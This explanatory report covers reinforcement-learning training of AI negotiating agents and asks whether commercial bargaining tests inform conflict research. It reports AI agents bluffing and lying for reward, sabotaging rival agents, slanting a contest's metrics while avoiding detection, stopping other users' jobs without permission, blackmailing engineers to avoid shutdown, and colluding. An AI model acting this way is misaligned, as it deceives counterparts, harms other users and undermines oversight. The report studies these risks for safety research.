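A prompt changes how an agent behaves in one task, while training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behavior in its higher-scoring attempts more likely. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, researchers trained a buyer built on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B on 802 products. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and the software prevented it from selling below cost. For a completed purchase, the reward was:

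Reward = (buyer's budget − price) ÷ |buyer's budget − seller's cost|

The researchers kept the reward between −1 and 1, and set it to 0 when there was no deal. If a buyer has a budget of $100 and the seller's cost is $40, the buyer gets 0.5 for paying $70 and 1 for paying $40. If the budget is only $30, any purchase would cost the buyer at least $40 and get −1, so walking away is better. An offer above the budget also ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

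Before training, the buyer tended to open close to its full budget. In the first 12 rounds of training, it learned to open much lower, and its share of the surplus rose. Between rounds 12 and 20, it asked for so much that many negotiations ended in deadlock. It then learned to combine low opening offers with more persuasion, and its results improved again. The trained buyer also did well against stronger sellers than the one it had trained with.

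The reward helps explain the deadlock. A buyer that closes 80 percent of its deals and takes 40 percent of the surplus in each has an average reward of 0.32. A buyer that closes 40 percent and takes 80 percent of the surplus has the same average reward, even though half as many worthwhile sales go through. The trained buyer eventually escaped the deadlock because persuasion let it close more deals while keeping prices low, but the reward did not include the seller's gain.

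Training for profit can also increase the total gain when an agent's main weakness is accepting too soon. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes an untrained seller with an item that cost $18.75. It accepted a buyer's offer of $19.00, a profit of 25 cents, because it could "secure a positive reward immediately". Another buyer, whom the seller never contacted, had a budget of $40.11. Selling to that buyer would have left more gain to divide. Later research on sellers trained for profit includes *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), which studies small models.

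### When training changes the deal rate

Bergemann and colleagues first trained two smaller Qwen models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models in negotiations against GPT-4.1.

Imitation made the models hold out for better terms. For example, the smaller model's share as a buyer against GPT-4.1 rose from 22 to 41 percent. But most deal rates fell. As a seller to GPT-4.1, the larger model went from closing 97 percent of worthwhile deals to 49 percent. Its share of each completed deal rose, but probably not enough to make up for the lost deals, so both sides likely ended up worse off. Even a share of 68 percent, the highest that either imitating model reached as a seller in any price group, would have given it about 34 percent of the available surplus with failures counted as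 zero, compared with about 38 percent before training.

Reinforcement learning reversed the change. The larger seller's deal rate rose to 99 percent and its share fell back to 40 percent, leaving it with slightly more in total than before any training.

The smaller buyer closed about 70 percent of its deals both before and after reinforcement learning, but its share fell from 41 to 20 percent. Bergemann and colleagues attribute such losses to a reward that favored closing deals. That can't fully explain this loss, because the buyer didn't close more deals. Up to 1.5 of the 2.5 points in the reward came from correct formatting, working commands and consistent offers, so training meant to improve the model's bargaining may have mainly taught it to meet those requirements.

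Oh and colleagues tried a gentler method with their MERIT score, which combines the buyer's share of the surplus, the price reduction and how closely the item matches what the buyer wanted. They prompted existing models with the formula and an instruction to estimate the seller's cost. They compared this with an ordinary prompt and with a fixed rule that starts at half the budget and raises the offer steadily. The table shows the buyer's average profit when it wanted a single product, counting failed negotiations as zero, with the deal rate in brackets.

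| Buyer | Ordinary prompt | MERIT prompt | Fixed offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $22.50 (99.6%) | $30.70 (99.1%) | $25.10 (50.4%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $14.40 (100%) | $24.10 (99.8%) | $6.30 (12.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6.10 (99.8%) | $19.60 (99.8%) | $40.60 (67.1%) |

With the MERIT prompt, all three models earned more and lost almost no deals. For Sonnet, private gain conflicted with joint gain, since the fixed rule doubled its profit compared with the MERIT prompt but a third of the sales failed. Someone who cared only about the buyer's money would choose the rule. The same rule worked badly for DeepSeek, whose counterpart left nearly nine times out of ten, so how an agent presents a tough offer seems to matter as much as the offer.

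Oh and colleagues also trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to imitate negotiations that people had preferred, without using reinforcement learning. When the buyer wanted one particular product, its score barely changed, from 1.325 to 1.332. When it could choose among similar products, its deal rate rose from 65 to 93 percent and its score from 0.99 to 1.46. Almost all of that improvement came from closing more deals, since failed negotiations count as zero and the average score per completed deal rose only from about 1.51 to 1.57.

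### Walking away from a losing deal

An agent is only doing its job when it refuses a bad deal, though the refusal can look tough. A seller whose lowest acceptable price for a bicycle is $40 loses nothing by refusing $35.

Agents don't always stop at the buyer's budget. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically sells for $1,000. The agent bargained the price down to $900 and bought the phone. Going over budget can cost a buyer far more than having a weaker agent than the seller, since buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2 percent more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's.

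Poorly designed training can weaken a model's ability to refuse a losing deal. In Bergemann and colleagues' tests, the smaller Qwen seller faced OpenAI's o3-mini in sales where no price suited both sides. Before training, it accepted a loss in 4 percent of them. Imitation cut this to 0.25 percent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 6.5 percent. The part of the reward that measured surplus gave zero for both a losing deal and walking away, so it did little to encourage walking away. The larger model stayed at 0.25 percent or below throughout. The reward for the Qwen3-30B buyer avoids this problem by giving −1 for a losing purchase.

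Agents that can't refuse a bad deal also make pressure more profitable. When no worthwhile deal was possible and o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5 percent, while o3 as a seller never did. Training an agent to keep to its limit protects its user and removes some of the reward for pushing agents past their limits. It is one of the few changes that both commercial customers and conflict researchers should clearly want.

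### Rewards that ignore lying

None of the rewards described above depends on whether an agent tells the truth. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* illustrates a valid response with a buyer who privately notes a budget of $50 and then says, "I can only do $35." If this bluff lowers the price, the reward will make the buyer more likely to bluff again. The trained buyer might therefore have become more persuasive through better arguments, better bluffs or both.

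The training data for gpt-oss-20b carries a similar risk, because the preferred conversations came from a market whose instructions allowed both sides to deceive. Oh and colleagues warn that tuning negotiators under such rules may teach them to reach their goals by lying. They didn't compare the model's honesty before and after training, so it is unknown whether this happened.

Permission to deceive may have helped buyers a little, but having several products to choose from helped more. For buyers with one product, average deal rates were 78.4 percent without permission to deceive and 78.6 percent with it, and the average MERIT score rose from 1.20 to 1.27. The paper reports that permission to deceive raised deal rates by 10.6 percentage points and the MERIT score by about 0.10, but those figures match the difference between buyers with several products and buyers with one, when both groups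 could deceive.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4.7 is still the best public evidence that commercial training can make a model less honest. That model's business training covered more than bargaining over prices, so the case doesn't show that every negotiation reward has this effect, but it does show that developers should check for it.

The designers of a training simulation could subtract points for false claims, but the average penalty per lie has to exceed the reward the lie brings. Suppose an invented rival bid raises an agent's reward by 0.2, and the checker catches half of such lies. A penalty of 0.3 would reduce the reward by only 0.15 on average, so the agent would still gain from lying. The penalty would have to exceed 0.4 to make lying a net loss.

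## Whether tests of buying and selling tell us about serious conflict

When a bicycle sale fails, each side loses only the deal, and most bargaining tests score that outcome as zero or slightly less. In the conflicts that Clifton and the Center on Long-Term Risk worry about, failure can do both sides lasting damage. A model's record as a buyer or seller is useful to conflict researchers only if the model behaves similarly in both settings.

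### What a sale can and cannot test

Honesty matters in both sales and serious conflict. A country that exaggerates its military strength and a seller who invents a rival bidder both take advantage of what the other side can't see, and Clifton gives private information as one of the main reasons rational parties fight. Avoidable impasse matters in both too, since two countries can miss a peaceful settlement by each demanding too much, just as two people can miss a sale.

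Keeping agreements matters in both commerce and serious conflict, but most commercial tests end once the parties agree, so agents have no chance to break the agreement. Agents in Vending-Bench Arena do have that chance, although some of the agreements they broke were meant to keep prices high.

Negotiating a sale doesn't test how an agent handles threats, because the worst a seller can normally do to a buyer is refuse to sell. Even in Liu's deliberately harsh benchmark, where opponents make very low offers, stall, invent deadlines and cite laws that don't exist, none threatens to hurt the client if the agent refuses.

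Commitments also carry less risk in a sale. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that small models trained to haggle over Craigslist goods learned to use phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit", which eventually appeared in 13.3 percent of their messages. A seller who bluffs about a final offer can still lower the price later. If two powerful systems could make binding commitments, the same habit might lead them to commit to incompatible demands, leaving neither able to back down.

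A cheated buyer can usually complain to the marketplace, reverse the payment or go to court. Agents dealing directly with one another may have none of these protections. Anthropic writes that they enter the market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". The parties to a conflict may also be unable to leave. Friendly agents did well in the MIT contest partly because their counterparts could walk away from unpleasant ones, an option neighboring countries don't have.

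Some behavior appears only in a crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises between AI models. In the open-ended ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 put avoiding escalation ahead of winning, while Claude accepted the risk of escalation in order to win. The paper suggests that GPT-5.2 learned restraint from ordinary training, in which people reward diplomatic language, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. Despite this restraint, two of GPT-5.2's crises reached all-out nuclear war, a level the model had not chosen itself. The paper also describes GPT-5.2 as acting against its own strategic interests, so a test that scored only winning would have penalized its restraint.

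### Three agents with incompatible goals

The software dispute in the Frontier Red Team's August 2026 publication is closer to a serious conflict than a sale is. In each episode, three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. They worked for four hours in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and a fourth machine held the original program. The team ran 120 episodes with each model it tested.

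Only one language could win, the agents could damage one another's work, and an agent that left would fail its user. Every model tested used sabotage, and some agents disguised their code as a rival's, although each agent was only following its own instructions.

The team sorted the episodes by outcome. Some ended by force, when one agent shut out the others, and some by passivity, when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce, which required every agent to agree to a resolution. The rest never settled.

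With Claude Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 episodes (98 percent) ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle. In many of the episodes that ended in a truce, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. They apologized, removed their malicious code, explained the problem and asked for a human to step in.

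In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program ran best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". Its rivals accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions. This is an impressive way to end a fight, and it resembles Clifton's idea of using a trusted simulation to decide who gets a territory. But a company whose agent lost a slanted contest might have wanted the agent to ask before giving up its assignment.

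Newer models generally did better, but Anthropic's Mythos-class models often locked out the other agents before resolving the conflict. In some episodes, an agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and made a truce. Anthropic concludes that willingness to cooperate can develop separately from other abilities, and that a more capable model can also use force sooner.

The 98 percent figure does not distinguish between episodes that were peaceful throughout and those in which an agent first defeated its rivals and then relented. The winner can restore everyone's access on a test server, but a late truce would not undo the damage from an attack on a power grid or a city. A test for serious conflict would therefore have to record the harm done along the way.

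Results from business simulations are a mixed guide to how models behave in this dispute. Opus 4.6 earned more in Vending-Bench than Opus 4.8 did, yet Opus 4.6 was among the models that left dozens of software disputes unresolved, while most of Opus 4.8's disputes were settled within two hours. Profit therefore did not predict which model would settle faster. But Andon Labs had also caught Opus 4.6 lying to suppliers and had found no such lies by Opus 4.8, so honesty in business did go with faster settlement. With only two models, this could easily be a coincidence. Comparing the two kinds of test across a dozen models would be an easy way to find out.

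The agents in each episode were also copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to predict what the others would accept. But similar agents can still end up in conflict. The same team had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score. Nobody yet knows how Mythos 5 would do against agents from OpenAI or Alibaba, or whether it would make a truce as quickly if its rivals worked for a hostile company.

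### Personal agents that share a budget or a calendar

Agents can also harm one another's users without fighting. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents whose users want different things from a shared resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and used up to five models in each. In every scenario, they compared a team of agents, one for each user, with a single coordinator that served everyone.

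In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents completed work worth 30 percent of the best possible total, compared with 64 percent for an Opus 5 coordinator. When the agents couldn't send messages, they completed 7 percent. Larger teams did worse, partly because many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

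Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen took what they needed by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 never did. Within the same scenario, episodes with this interference usually had higher total scores, perhaps because an agent was at least setting priorities. A test that measured only the group's total would therefore reward this behavior, even though users who lost their jobs would have good reason to object.

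In a second setting, agents shared a food order or a trip booking, and one user had a request, such as paying more than an even share so that others could pay less. A coordinator honored the request about twice as often as a team did. In most team episodes, at least one agent made a change that violated the request, such as removing an item the user had asked for. In more than half of the episodes with Claude teams, an agent also made an unfounded claim about a person.

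Greed explains little of this, because the agent that placed the order often had not seen the request. Someone had sent that agent the request in 94 to 99 percent of the episodes in which a team placed an order, but the message had reached its working context in time in only 47 to 67 percent. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honored the request 73 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent in unchanged reruns.

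Better instructions helped at least as much in a simulated clinic, where agents tried to get urgent patients into a full calendar. At first, Opus 5 teams succeeded with 70.5 percent of patients. After the researchers told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call, the success rate rose to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the coordinator.

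Companies that sell personal assistants have a reason to make these repairs, since customers will complain if their requests are lost from a group order. The repairs would prevent some real disputes, but they work because the users have little reason to deceive one another and can all use software with the same rules. Two governments in a standoff might still disagree after reading every message, and neither would let a single coordinator decide.

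### Whether trained behavior carries over

No published experiment seems to have trained a model to buy and sell and then tested how it handles threats or escalation. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of training, and much of it is discouraging.

In earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, models from across the industry had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced Claude's misbehavior largely to a gap in its safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats. Those chats had been enough to make a chatbot behave well, but not once the model could use tools and act by itself.

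The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. Misconduct on their tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3 percent. But training on cases that resembled the test didn't reduce misconduct in separate audits, so it mainly made the problem harder to detect.

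Training on three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma lowered misconduct on the tests as much as training on about 85 million tokens of cases that resembled the tests, and the model also did better in the audits. A developer who catches an agent inventing rival bids might therefore get more lasting results by training it to advise sellers tempted to do the same, and to explain why that would be wrong, than by correcting it in thousands of simulated sales.

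Seven months later, however, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values depending on documents they had been trained on beforehand. Two developers could therefore use the same bargaining exercises and get different results outside them.

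Bad habits seem to spread more easily. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that when as little as 1 percent of the training examples showed misconduct, models became dishonest in other settings, including high-stakes ones where they were under pressure. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model to maximize its own gain in bargaining. It lied more afterward, even though nothing in the reward favored lying and the training penalized large departures from the original model. When buyer and seller trained together, they reached a one-sided outcome that destroyed much of the gain from trade. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 also became less honest after business training, but the small model is a cleaner comparison because its training had a single goal.

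Skill at getting a better price also carries over, at least to new opponents. The buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* earned an average reward of 0.41 against GPT-5.4, which it had not faced in training. GPT-5.4 earned 0.18 when it played the buyer.

These results suggest that commercial training could spread toughness and dishonesty more widely than good conduct. But they come from different models and very different tasks, and none involves a serious conflict. A developer could run a fairly simple direct test by training one copy of a model to earn money from sales, leaving another copy unchanged, and putting both through the software dispute and a set of threats. Anthropic has trained a model for business and built the dispute, so it could run most of this experiment now.

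### Useful by-product or false reassurance

The best argument for commercial testing is that companies can afford it. Staging disputes between agents is expensive. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens, and they write that most researchers can't yet afford such experiments. A company that expects to sell millions of shopping agents can pay for the experiments and for staff to maintain the software and read the transcripts.

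A simulated market also contains much of what a conflict test needs, including private limits, messages and a record of who promised what. Researchers can add a threat by rewriting the scenario. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes a scenario in which an airport negotiates landing fees with an airline. The airline can be calm or aggressive, and its threat can be subtle or obvious.

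Repetition may be the most valuable feature of commercial testing. Models change every few months, so a one-time conflict study soon describes models that few people use. If a developer ran a bargaining test on every release and included a few conflict scenarios, researchers could see whether each new model was more likely to make threats than the last. Vending-Bench, which was built to measure business ability, has already revealed collusion and lies.

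The best argument against commercial testing is that it usually scores an agent on its own gain, and training on that score makes better exploiters as readily as better negotiators. *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark for trade negotiations, warns that methods for improving persuasion and bargaining could be misused in high-stakes economic or diplomatic settings. Dafoe and colleagues hope that improvements in coercion will cancel out if they are widely shared, but some governments and companies may get the most capable agents well before others.

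Commercial tests could give false reassurance. A developer could report that its agent almost never reaches an impasse and never lies to a supplier, and readers might assume that it would also be safe in a diplomatic crisis. That assumption could be wrong because, as Kutasov and colleagues' experience suggests, training on cases like those in a test can improve the score without fixing the wider problem. A good record in sales might also make it harder to argue for a separate conflict test.

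These objections are strongest against tests that rank agents only by profit or surplus share, as several of the best-known tests do. They are much weaker against tests that also report how everyone else fared. Whether developers would pay to add those measurements depends on who benefits from them.

### What to add, and who might pay

Joint surplus is the easiest measure to add, because the designers already know both sides' limits. Marketplaces such as Xianyu would be natural customers, since they want buyers and sellers to come back. A company that sells agents to only one side has less reason to care about joint surplus. The measure is also not enough by itself, as the case of the users whose computing jobs disappeared shows.

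A test of avoidable impasse should exclude negotiations in which no deal would have suited both sides, and allow for the failures that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved unavoidable. Large buyers would probably pay for such a test, since failing to reach a deal with a good supplier costs them money. Vendors might pay too, such as Pactum, whose 2021 price list included a fee for each successful negotiation.

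Tests of deception are harder to sell. A business will pay to learn whether its agent lies to it or believes other agents' lies, but it has less reason to test whether the agent lies to suppliers, since a profitable lie hurts only the supplier. Marketplaces, insurers and legal departments have more reason to pay for that test, because they deal with the complaints. The test should compare each claim with facts that the designers put in the scenario, and rely as little as possible on the model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so models may increasingly be able to plan a lie without writing the plan down. The score should also separate lies told for gain from details made up carelessly, like those in the group orders.

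Threats need the most new work, beginning with a definition. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) offers a usable one. An agent makes a threat when it uses coercive language to change what a partner does, stating or implying bad consequences if the partner doesn't comply. Firm preferences and plain explanations of the rules don't count. With this definition, a test could record how often an agent makes threats, as well as how it responds to them.

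Responses to threats are hard to score. In Clifton's extortion example, a target that gives in loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. If a test stages one such threat and scores the target's own result, giving in scores better than refusing. The same is true if the test adds the two sides' results together, because giving in totals 0, the same as if nobody had made a threat, while refusing totals −12.

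The answer changes if threateners can learn how an agent usually behaves. Suppose the target refuses with probability r, and the threatener always carries out the threat after a refusal. The threatener gains 5(1 − r) − 2r = 5 − 7r on average, so threatening is worthwhile only when r is below 5/7, or about 71 percent. An agent that refuses half the time still attracts threats and loses an average of 7.5 per threat, which is worse than always giving in. An agent known to refuse three quarters of the time loses nothing, because threateners can expect a loss from threatening it.

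A good test would therefore let threateners observe an agent's past behavior and decide whether to threaten it. It would also need to check for overreaction, because an agent that answers every insult with maximum retaliation might deter a few extortionists but start many unnecessary fights. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a research plan, asks which kinds of punishment would preserve deterrence without making AI systems vengeful.

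Businesses would pay for part of this testing. The airport in the landing-fee scenario, for example, would want to know whether an airline could bully its agent. But few customers would pay to find out how a shopping agent behaves when someone threatens a city. That work needs support from developers' safety teams, charities such as the Center on Long-Term Risk, or governments. Governments and developers already support related research. China's National Natural Science Foundation helped pay for TradeWar, and *Worse Together* came out of Anthropic's fellowship program.

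Tests that measure harm to outsiders have the fewest willing buyers. In a price cartel, for example, the sellers benefit, and the customers who overpay usually don't know the cartel exists. Competition authorities and consumer groups have the clearest reason to fund a test that also scores what those customers pay. Developers might contribute if courts held them responsible for cartels their agents formed, and a large retailer could want the same test for its suppliers' agents, because it would be the one overpaying.
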